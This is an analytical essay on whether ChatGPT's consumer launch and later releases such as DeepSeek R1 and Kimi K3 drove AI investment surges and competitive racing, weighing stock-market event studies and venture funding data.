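# Do consumer-facing AI launches drive investment surges that intensify racing?

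## What the question is and how it can be tested

The AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free "research preview" for gathering feedback, and had built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. Over the following months, investors put large sums into AI companies, and the big technology firms rushed to release their own chatbots. Many observers concluded that ChatGPT had set off a race. If they are right, how a developer releases a system affects how fast and how carefully the rest of the industry works, and a developer worried about safety might do better to release the same system more quietly.

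ChatGPT's user base grew extraordinarily fast by any count, but the best-known figure is uncertain. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS, based on traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported a much lower number, just over 30 million, from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own figures. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Roose's article, found the lower number more reliable because Similarweb extrapolates from browser extensions. The error matters less for a question about investment than it would elsewhere, because investors acted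 on the number in circulation. Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC*, was still stating the 100 million figure as fact that July. The later growth is better documented. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025.

Roose's column is also an early and full statement of the race claim. Google declared a "code red" and fast-tracked many of its AI products, the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. In the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of a policy research group, spoke of "a race to the bottom". But rivalry also helped to produce the launch that supposedly started the race. Roose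 reported that OpenAI's executives had ordered the chatbot at about two weeks' notice, partly because some of them feared that rivals would release their own first.

### Consumer launches and enterprise releases

Most writing on how developers release AI systems is about openness. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. ChatGPT falls near the middle, under "hosted access", where the model runs on the developer's servers and users see only a simple interface. API access, which lets other developers build a model into their own software, ranks as more open because it gives researchers more to work with. By this measure, ChatGPT was less open than the API access OpenAI already offered, yet it reached far more people.

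*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this by separating availability from access. A model may be available to everyone but unusable for people who lack the hardware or skill to run it, while a well-designed interface lets people with no technical training use it immediately. Visibility and payment also matter for investment, because investors cannot react to a product they have not heard of, and a free product with many users gives them evidence of demand but little of revenue. A *deployment channel* is therefore the route by which a capability reaches users, described by who can get access, how visible it is and who pays. A *consumer launch* is a release that any member of the public can use directly. An *enterprise release* is one that a developer sells or offers mainly to businesses and other developers, often through an API or to selected customers.

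Real releases mix these features. In June 2022 GitHub (2022), a site where programmers store and share code, put its coding assistant Copilot on general sale after a year of technical preview. Any individual could buy it, as with a consumer product, but only people who write code had a reason to. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the public could not use the model, which was offered to nearly 50 partners and later to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic nevertheless told the public that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in critical infrastructure.

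| Release | Who had access | How visible | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone | Quiet at first, worldwide within weeks | Nobody at first; an optional $20 monthly plan from February 2023 |
| GitHub Copilot, June 2022 | Any individual developer | Mainly among programmers | The user, $10 a month; free for verified students and some open-source maintainers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | Public announcement and press coverage | The organisations, by volume of use |

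These mixed cases can help test whether visibility or access matters more. If a widely publicized restricted model influences investors as much as a public one does, then visibility matters more, and a developer gains little by keeping the product from the public while advertising what it can do.

### From a launch to a race

The argument is a chain of causal claims. A launch changes what investors believe about AI, so they invest more in AI companies. Those companies spend the money on computing, and new rivals enter. Developers then face more rivals with more computing power, so they work faster and take less care. Each claim needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one does little to support the next.

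Evidence that a launch changed beliefs would be a jump in the share prices of companies that stand to gain from AI, or analysts revising their forecasts soon after the launch. A launch could change beliefs without making them more accurate. There is often a *perception gap* between what AI systems can do and what investors and the public think they can do. A vivid product might narrow this gap, or it might raise expectations beyond what the systems can do. According to Roose, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feared that hype over ChatGPT would inflate expectations for later releases, and publicly called the product "incredibly limited".

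To test the effect on investment, one would look for an *investment surge*, a rise in AI investment above its pre-release trend. It also matters whether the money is new or moved from other sectors, although a dollar moved from a software company to an AI company buys as many chips as a new one.

The next link has two parts, computing and rivals. Computing can be measured through *capital expenditure*, spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Rivals are harder to count, because most new AI companies do not compete with OpenAI. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, classified American start-ups whose products depend on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and found that only 1.3% of them build core models, infrastructure or data layers. The great majority build on models from a few established suppliers. New companies of that kind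 give those suppliers more customers, and possibly more revenue to compete for, but they add hardly any *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train models near the highest current level of capability.

*Racing* means that developers speed up, or spend less on safety, because they fear being overtaken. Observable signs include shorter gaps between the end of training and release, less testing, and a smaller share of staff or computing for safety work. A test for racing also needs evidence of motive, since a developer may speed up because its tools have improved.

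A launch can also intensify racing without an investment surge. Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it did not need venture capital to respond. A chatbot that answers questions threatens a search engine whether or not investors notice. Evidence that Google hurried after the release therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT intensified racing, but it does not show that this happened through investment.

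### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that ChatGPT started the boom may mean that an investment surge followed the launch, that the launch caused the surge, or that releasing ChatGPT as a consumer product, specifically, caused it. Testing the first claim requires only dated investment figures and a reasonable estimate of the earlier trend. Testing the second requires an estimate of what investors would have done without the launch. Testing the third requires a comparison with a world in which OpenAI had sold the same capability only to businesses and developers. The third claim is the one that matters to a developer choosing how to release a model, because if investors respond to the capability alone, a less public release changes little.

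ChatGPT comes unusually close to a test of the channel, because OpenAI was already selling much the same technology. On 28 November 2022, two days before the launch, it released text-davinci-003 to developers. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* describes that model as largely equivalent to earlier ones that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed people who made the chatbot. John Schulman said that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the earlier models were "fundamentally the same technology" but that the public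 reacted totally differently. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compares this to web browsers, which existed from 1990 but caught the public's attention only with Netscape in 1994.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at the same time. Liam Fedus, another of Heaven's interviewees, said that the conversational data OpenAI added in training had "a big positive impact", and the head of a customer service start-up told Dowd that the quality of the output had improved sharply. Benchmarks may also miss improvements that users notice straight away. Still, the case suggests that a very large public reaction did not require a large advance in underlying capability. One launch is not enough to determine how much of the reaction came from the chat window, how much from the free price and how much from the better conversation.

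### Event studies, difference-in-differences and counterfactuals

Economists have a few standard ways to test whether one event caused another or only came before it. One is an *event study*, which compares asset prices in a short window around an event with what they would normally have done. Suppose a hypothetical chip maker's shares usually rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. On the day of a launch, the market rises 2% and the shares rise 5%. The market's rise accounts for 3 percentage points of that (1.5 × 2), and the other 2 are the *abnormal return*, the part that general market movements do not explain. Researchers then compare the abnormal return with how far the shares usually stray from their expected path. If they often stray by 2 points on days without news, the result is not evidence that the launch moved them.

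The method works best when the news is a surprise, comes at a known time and doesn't coincide with other news. ChatGPT was certainly a surprise. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The real number passed a million within five days. The timing is much less clear. Few investors can have known on 30 November that anything important had happened, and the news spread over weeks as the user numbers came out. A window of a day or two may miss most of the effect, while a window of two months includes the effects of many other events. The launch also coincided with other news. That afternoon, the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, signalled that interest rate rises would slow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks rally after Fed chair signals slowdown in rate hikes*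 (2022), the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 3.1% that day and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, rose 6.2%. The rise in Microsoft's share price that day probably had little to do with ChatGPT.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose AI start-ups raise $10 million a month before a launch and $13 million after it, while funding for other software start-ups falls from $10 million to $8 million. The estimated effect of the launch is $5 million a month, assuming that AI funding would also have fallen to $8 million without it. Researchers check this assumption by looking at whether funding for the two groups moved in parallel before the launch.

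The launch must also leave the comparison group unaffected, which it rarely does with investment. Suppose half of the $2 million fall came from investors who left other software for AI. Without the launch, both groups would have raised $9 million, so the true effect on AI is $4 million and the estimate of $5 million is too high. The two groups together raised $21 million instead of $18 million, so only $3 million of the $4 million was extra money and the other $1 million moved from other software.

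In a real example, Bena and colleagues compared how many new firms formed in American industries whose tasks suit generative AI and in industries whose tasks do not. After the technology spread, the number of new firms grew by over 20% more in the exposed industries, and monthly data showed no systematic divergence between the two groups beforehand. This careful study supports the view that generative AI brought in new companies. However, it cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect, because the "after" period in the monthly data starts with the release of an image generator in August 2022. It also cannot separate the effect of the channel from that of the capability, because the exposed industries got both at once.

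The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the launch. Both methods above are meant to estimate it, but neither works well when a launch only brings forward something that would have happened anyway. For example, if investment rises from $5 billion a month before a launch to $7 billion a month after it, the launch appears to have added $48 billion over two years ($2 billion × 24 months). But if a rival would have launched a similar product six months later, with the same result, the launch added only the first six months of extra investment, or $12 billion. Those six months could still matter for racing, because they leave six months less for safety research.

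### What else was happening at the end of 2022

A confounder is something other than the launch that also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the launch's. There were several in late 2022, and they did not all affect the outcome in the same direction.

Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. It began with a hosted version and planned to release the model itself later, but Solaiman recounts that the model leaked after 12 days. Investors were therefore already looking at generative AI before ChatGPT. Stable Diffusion may also have helped cause ChatGPT's launch. A Forbes report quoted by Willison says that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in the autumn but changed course in November, as tools like Stable Diffusion made the field grow rapidly. If Stable Diffusion contributed to both the investment and the launch, ChatGPT's own effect on investment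 would look larger than it was. This is less of a problem for the broader claim about consumer launches, because the public could use Stable Diffusion too, and some of the investment wrongly credited to ChatGPT would still be the result of a public release.

By the launch, interest rates had risen six times since March 2022, to between 3.75% and 4%, the highest level in 15 years. High rates hurt companies whose profits are far in the future, including most AI start-ups, so a simple before-and-after comparison of funding could understate the launch's effect. A hint on launch day that the rises would slow pushed share prices up, so a similar comparison of share prices could overstate it.

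The slump in venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies, also makes the question harder to test. Using data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, Dowd showed that funding for AI start-ups rose early in 2023 while funding for most others fell. The gap may reflect new enthusiasm for AI, or investors with money to place who saw few attractive alternatives. One founder told Dowd that investors would not take a meeting about anything that did not use generative AI. A launch in a healthier market might have drawn just as much attention but moved less money out of other sectors.

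Well-informed investors could have been responding to GPT-4, OpenAI's next and much stronger model, rather than to ChatGPT. Murati said that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out, and The Decoder was reporting rumours of a release in early 2023, along with an OpenAI funding programme that would probably give start-ups early access. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and was soon running its Bing search chatbot on what OpenAI called a next-generation model, so it probably knew much more than ChatGPT's users did. According to Roose, OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4 in early 2023 together with a few chatbots for the public to try. The realistic alternative to the 30 November launch was therefore a public chatbot from OpenAI a few months later, with a better model.

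## How stock markets reacted to model releases

Share prices are the quickest evidence of whether a launch changed investors' beliefs, because a fund can trade within seconds, while a venture deal takes weeks or months. But the evidence is indirect. OpenAI had no listed shares when it released ChatGPT, so investors who became more optimistic about its technology had to buy other shares, such as those of Microsoft, a chip maker or a company that might save money by using a chatbot. A rise in those prices can show that investors changed their minds, but it gives AI developers no money directly.

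### Why a product people can try might move prices

Before ChatGPT, investors could learn about language models from research papers or an API. Few investors can turn a small gain in a paper's benchmark scores into a sales forecast, and an API is useful mainly to people who write software. With a chatbot, investors can type in a question from their own work and judge the answer, which can close the perception gap without any change in the technology. A popular product's user numbers are also evidence of demand. Each investor knows that others have seen those numbers, which matters to anyone hoping to sell the shares later at a higher price.

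One objection to the perception-gap explanation is that specialists could have acted before the chatbot launched. A few funds that understood OpenAI's models in early 2022 could have bought the right shares until prices reflected what they knew, and the launch would then have had no further effect. If specialists set prices this way, prices should move when facts about capability or cost first become available. If the perception gap matters, prices should move when a product becomes widely visible, even if specialists have known the facts for weeks.

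### ChatGPT: three results that seem to conflict

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang studied companies that might gain from using generative AI in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023). They took 19,265 job task descriptions from a US occupational database and had an OpenAI model judge whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes. They used millions of public employee profiles to work out how many jobs exposed to such tools each listed company had. They calculated the return from buying the most exposed fifth of companies and betting against the least exposed fifth, which cancels out much of the general movement of the market.

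This portfolio earned about 5% in the two weeks after the launch. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports a daily return of 0.44%, which compounds to between 4.5% and 5% over ten or eleven trading days. The return was about as large when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same industry, so it did not come only from technology shares beating the rest. It kept growing, to over 9% by the end of March 2023. They infer that prices took time to reflect the news, which fits the idea that investors learned about the product gradually as people tried it.

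Interest rates may also explain part of the gain. The more exposed companies had fewer physical assets and higher market values relative to their assets. Such companies often gain more when investors expect lower rates, and the Federal Reserve chair's speech came on the afternoon of the launch. Adjusting for the overall market removes only part of this effect. Even if ChatGPT caused the whole 5% gain, it went to companies with many office workers. The gain is good evidence that investors took the technology more seriously, but weak evidence that they wanted to finance the companies building it.

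*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) is a short-window event study of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft stocks. ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on any of them, and Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no significant effect on Microsoft's stock. The significant gains came when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and when Apple put it into the iPhone's operating system. The result could support the consumer channel because these are consumer products, but the announcements were also about the listed company's own business, and their timing was much clearer than that of the news about ChatGPT.

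The third result comes from cryptocurrency markets. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023, Finance Research Letters) studied crypto tokens issued by projects that describe themselves as AI-related. It used tokens because few listed companies depended almost wholly on AI. The main group had 16 tokens, including that of SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. The projects behind them had little connection to OpenAI. In the month after ChatGPT's launch, these tokens gained 10.7% to 15.6% more than other crypto assets, and over two months they gained 35.5% to 41.3% more.

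The one-month estimate is uncertain. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave mixed results, as did tests of whether the AI and comparison tokens had moved in parallel before the launch. Saggu and Ante therefore used a synthetic version of the method, which gives more weight to the comparison tokens and earlier days that best match the AI tokens. Their basic one-month estimate was 11.2% with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2% to a gain of about 24%. The top of the published range, 15.6%, comes from a comparison with a single index, which leaves nothing to reweight, so the ordinary method gives the same number. The two-month gain has much stronger statistical support, but many other events occurred in that period.

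Their evidence on attention is more relevant to the perception gap. After the launch, AI tokens, but not other tokens, tended to rise on days when Google searches for "AI" or "ChatGPT" rose. Coverage on financial news wires had little or no relation to the price of either group. Saggu and Ante conclude that small investors rather than institutions drove the gains. The direction of cause is uncertain, since rising prices can also lead people to search. Still, ChatGPT seems to have revealed little about the value of unrelated crypto projects, so some of this buying probably reflected excitement rather than a better understanding of AI.

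All three results can be true because they measure different things. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its shares typically rise or fall 1.5% a day more than expected, its value changes by an unexplained $22.5 billion on an ordinary day. An event study of that company couldn't detect a $10 billion gain from a launch. A launch could also help one part of such a company and hurt another, as a chatbot might help Google's cloud business but hurt its search engine. Eisfeldt and colleagues could detect a much smaller daily effect because they averaged over many exposed companies, which removes most of the variation specific to each one. Crypto tokens are small and speculative, so a modest amount of new money can move their prices a lot.

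Shares in small listed companies moved somewhat like the tokens. Saggu and Ante cite press reports that C3.ai, a business software company, rose 28% after saying it would build ChatGPT into its tools, and that the media company BuzzFeed rose 120% after announcing it would use OpenAI's technology. Shares in BigBear.ai and SoundHound AI also rose, although neither company had any connection with ChatGPT. *A trillion dollars race* (2025) examined US-listed companies more widely and found statistically significant abnormal returns for those that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings.

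Terada's null result therefore does not rule out a long-run effect of the launch on the largest companies. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Olson and Silverman credited it with enormous gains for the same group in *ChatGPT's US$8 tril birthday gift to Big Tech*. But a two-year rise also reflects profits, interest rates and every later model, so the $8 trillion in their title is not an estimate of the launch's effect.

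### DeepSeek R1: a cost shock that arrived a week late

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the trained model and run it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) describes R1 as roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $2.19 per million tokens it returned, about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with one estimate of $79 million for GPT-4.

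American share prices barely responded for several days. Most of the movement came between the close of trading on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. According to Taboga, early adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had already circulated by then. Public attention was also slow to rise. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network. Soon after 20 January, posting increased slightly in groups close to AI, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. Most other groups stayed quiet until 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart.

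The perception gap predicts this delay. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in a technical report on 27 December, a month before Nvidia's shares fell, and the model and its prices had been available since 20 January. If a few specialists who knew these facts were enough to set the share price, it should have fallen sooner.

However, the pattern of losses suggests that investors were reacting to the model's low cost rather than to the chatbot's popularity. A popular consumer app threatens companies with rival apps, yet Meta rose 1.9% and Microsoft fell only 2.1%. The heavy losses were among companies that make or supply chips, which makes sense if investors suddenly thought that AI developers would need much less computing than they had planned to buy. An equally popular app with ordinary costs would not have given investors that reason to sell Nvidia.

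DeepSeek's low cost probably explains which stocks investors sold, and its growing visibility helps explain when they sold them. It is less certain how much of the timing was due to the app, because the app's rise and outside analyses of DeepSeek's self-reported costs came in the same few days. A cautious investor might have waited for those analyses regardless of the app's popularity. The sell-off also caused some of the attention. Nvidia's loss of about $590 billion in market value was itself major news, and in most of the groups for which Huynh and colleagues had enough data, activity peaked between one and two days after the start of 27 January.

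R1 also fits poorly with the view that consumer launches attract investment, because its immediate effect was to make investors value the computing supply chain less. A visible product can evidently spread pessimism about AI spending as quickly as optimism. Investors may have overreacted, since analysts later doubted DeepSeek's cost claims and demand for AI chips kept growing.

### Kimi K3: a faster reaction and different losers

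Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights. Kimi K3 also came close to the leading American models, placing third on a widely used index of model performance. But it was not especially cheap, since running all the tests in that index cost 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Stock prices moved almost at once. Taboga gives the following changes for the two episodes.

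| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but the largest losses in July 2026 were at two smaller Chinese developers. One of them, Zhipu AI, had the best-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared. Large Chinese companies that also build models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly moved. The same difference between pure plays and diversified companies helps reconcile the ChatGPT results. Taboga interprets the pattern as a reaction to news of one more credible supplier at existing prices, which hurts developers with little else to sell. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, was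 reportedly seeking to go public at a valuation of about $30 billion.

Investors may have needed a hit app to notice R1, but by July 2026 they no longer seemed to need one. One reason may be that professional investors had started to watch AI releases closely. Before an OpenAI event in October 2025, the portfolio manager Tim Ghriskey told a reporter that any information about OpenAI's products would help investors judge other companies, even though "we can't play OpenAI directly" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Outside assessments also came faster. The performance index published its results for Kimi K3 the day after the model's release. If this explanation is right, a consumer launch had the largest extra effect on investors' beliefs when they knew least about AI, and a launch like ChatGPT's would change those beliefs less today.

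Two episodes cannot establish that. Taboga calls the figures descriptive and does not try to isolate the effect of either model. They are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. Both windows overlapped with a season of company earnings reports, and the July window also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. These events could have added to the effect of a release or hidden part of it, so the models' effect could be smaller or larger than the falls. Choosing the window also involves some judgement, and picking the days when prices moved most makes a reaction look clearer than it was.

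### What happens around an ordinary release

Studies that cover many releases are less vulnerable to unrelated news on any one day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how strongly its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. Across 29 releases from five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI), the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. The response to 36 releases from other developers was smaller.

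Borri and colleagues' other results do not favour public attention as the main cause. The most exposed companies also earned higher returns on average over the whole period from March 2024 to March 2026, by 0.60% a week. The gap was still 0.58% when they removed the part of AI use that moved with Google searches about AI. It was also wider when they measured exposure using the activity of paying or experienced users rather than new or casual ones. This contrasts with the crypto tokens of 2022, whose prices rose with searches, though the two findings cover different assets and years. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately developers, so its data can show that heavy professional use matters to share prices, but not how much a mass-market chatbot matters.

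Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether major AI releases affect government bonds, which have no direct link to AI. They reasoned that releases should move even these assets if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Around 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, yields on long-term US Treasury bonds (the annual return that a buyer locks in) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. To check whether chance could explain the fall, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. The fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days once they allowed for the number of bonds tested.

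Bond yields fell mainly around 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In simple theory, faster growth should instead raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Investors may have expected AI's gains to go mostly to wealthy households, which save more and so buy more bonds, but Andrews and Farboodi cannot distinguish this explanation from several others. The direct benefit to AI companies would be small. A company with $10 billion of debt would save $10 million a year if its yield were 0.1 percentage points lower.

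In the same study, Nvidia's stock and the S&P 500 mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. Releases may still matter to Nvidia, because prices already reflect what investors expect. Investors had expected GPT-5 for months, for example, so its release could move prices only if it was better or worse than they expected. Over many releases, good and bad surprises cancel out, even if steady progress makes Nvidia far more valuable. But the result does suggest that ChatGPT and R1 were unusual, and that they are a poor basis for predicting how markets will react to a typical launch.

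*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) comes closest to testing whether it matters how a model is released. It compares 23 open-weight releases with 24 closed ones. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect was close to zero. Differences in the models' performance, distance from the best model at the time, Metaculus forecasts or, among open models, country of origin did not explain the split. Open models may raise yields by allowing more companies to invest in their own AI, which increases demand for borrowing. The results for technology shares were too imprecise to show whether open releases raised or lowered their prices.

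### How to test the deployment channel

None of these three studies compares consumer launches with enterprise releases. Borri and colleagues sorted releases by developer, Andrews and Farboodi by the change in forecasts, and Björkegren mainly by whether the weights were open. Openness is a poor proxy for whether a release was aimed at consumers or businesses, because R1 had open weights and a very popular app, while many closed models reach chatbot users and business customers on the same day.

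Evidence from Taiwan also leaves open whether consumer launches affect share prices differently from other releases. Chou, Chen and He (2026), in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, compared Taiwanese shares that investors regard as AI stocks with shares in similar companies after OpenAI's announcements. The AI stocks did better, and their lead grew over longer periods. The response depended on how original the announced product was and how widely brokers and financial websites recognised a share as an AI stock. The recognition finding fits an attention effect, since recognition affects which shares people think of buying. But neither finding separates consumer products from others, because an original product can be a chatbot or a tool for programmers.

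A researcher could test this by recoding the dates that Andrews and Farboodi published. The table shows how some of those dates might be recoded according to who could get access on the day.

| Date | Release | Who could use it that day | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 | Anyone, free | Consumer |
| 6 February 2023 | Google's Bard | Selected testers; the public from March | Announcement only |
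| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 | Paying ChatGPT users; selected businesses and developers | Mixed |
| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selected developers and business customers | Enterprise |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT users, including some on the free plan, and developers | Consumer and enterprise |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Developers, through the API | Enterprise |

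The next step would be to replace bond yields with the abnormal returns of companies that depend heavily on AI, and to estimate a separate path for each kind of release:

Δy(t) = Σⱼ [αⱼ C(t, j) + βⱼ E(t, j)] + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the abnormal return on day t, and C(t, j) and E(t, j) count the consumer and enterprise releases j trading days earlier. Negative values of j cover the days before a release, when leaks could move prices. The last term, ε(t), covers everything else. Adding up the α values from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it gives the total movement around a consumer launch, and adding up the β values gives the total for an enterprise release. The difference between the totals is the estimated effect of the channel. To test whether that difference could be due to chance, the researcher would shuffle the consumer and enterprise labels among the same dates thousands of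 times and count how often a difference at least as large appears. The calculation should also control for how much each model improved on earlier ones, because otherwise the estimate could include the effect of releasing a better model.

The main obstacle is that developers now release most leading models to everyone at once, leaving few enterprise-only releases. One of those few, GPT-4.1, came less than two weeks after the large American tariff announcements of April 2025, which disrupted every market. Staggered releases might work better. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to developers in April and added it to ChatGPT in May, so a researcher could compare market reactions on the two dates, although by the second date investors had already had a month to learn what the model could do. ChatGPT's own launch can't be used this way because OpenAI released it and a similar model for developers only two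 days apart, and any window long enough to catch a slow reaction includes both releases.

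## Venture funding and new companies after ChatGPT

Venture capital records list the date, size and recipient of each deal, so unlike share prices, they directly measure the money that reaches start-ups. But they are easy to misread because ChatGPT came out during a steep fall in venture funding. AI's share of the total could jump even if AI companies raised little more than before.

### The first quarter after the launch

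The earliest detailed comparison comes from Carta, whose records cover the start-ups that use its software. It looks at Series A rounds, which are usually a start-up's first large funding after "seed" money. Dowd found that AI companies raised $754 million in these rounds in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the previous quarter. Series A funding for other companies fell 54%, to just under $2.1 billion. AI's share of the total rose from 10% to 27%.

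The jump in AI's share exaggerates the growth in AI funding. Those percentages imply that AI companies raised about $477 million in the last quarter of 2022 and other companies about $4.6 billion. If AI funding had stayed at $477 million, the fall in other funding would still have raised AI's share to about 18%, which accounts for roughly half of the jump. If AI funding had risen to $754 million while other funding held steady, the share would have reached only 14%.

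AI companies gained about $277 million in Series A funding, while other start-ups lost about $2.5 billion. Even if all the extra AI money had been diverted from other start-ups, it would explain only about a ninth of their loss, so most of the lost money left Series A rounds altogether.

The size of ChatGPT's effect depends on how much AI funding there would have been without it. If funding would have stayed level, the launch added at most $277 million. If it would have fallen by 54%, like other venture funding, to about $220 million, the launch could account for over $500 million. Two quarters of data aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer. The quarters also don't cleanly separate funding before and after the launch, because the earlier one includes December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, and investors may have agreed some of the early 2023 deals before they had paid ChatGPT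 any attention.

The Decoder's *AI startups reach record funding of nearly $50 billion in 2023* dates the first surge in AI investment to the end of 2022, when Stability AI, the writing tool Jasper and the audio and video editor Descript all raised large sums. All three offered products that ordinary people could use, and announced their rounds in October or November, before ChatGPT came out.

### AI funding in 2023

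Data firms disagree widely about which companies count as AI companies. Estimates of worldwide AI funding in 2023 include $42.5 billion (Crowdfund Insider, *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year*, 2024), nearly $50 billion (Tech Brew, 2024, using Crunchbase data) and $90.9 billion (PitchBook, *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Report Preview*). Comparing one year from one series with the next year from another could therefore show a boom or slump that didn't happen.

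The American figures that PitchBook publishes with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) go back furthest. The totals in the table come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | All US venture funding | AI companies | All other companies | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6bn | $121.2bn | $237.4bn | 34% |
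| 2022 | $236.6bn | $84.1bn | $152.5bn | 36% |
| 2023 | $166.2bn | $70.6bn | $95.6bn | 42% |
| 2024 | $215.2bn | $115.8bn | $99.4bn | 54% |
| 2025 | $319.2bn | $209.0bn | $110.2bn | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $412.7bn | $355.9bn | $56.8bn | 86% |

In the first full year after ChatGPT, American AI companies raised 16% less than in the year before. Other companies raised 37% less, so AI's share of the total rose. But that share had already been climbing by roughly 3.5 percentage points a year, from about 15% in 2016 to about 36% in 2022. At that pace it would have reached 39% in 2023, and it reached just over 42%. The difference is worth between $5 billion and $6 billion, less than the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly put into OpenAI that January. On this broad definition of AI, then, 2023 brought hardly any investment surge. The share was 11 points above the same trend line by 2024,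 and almost 20 points above it by 2025.

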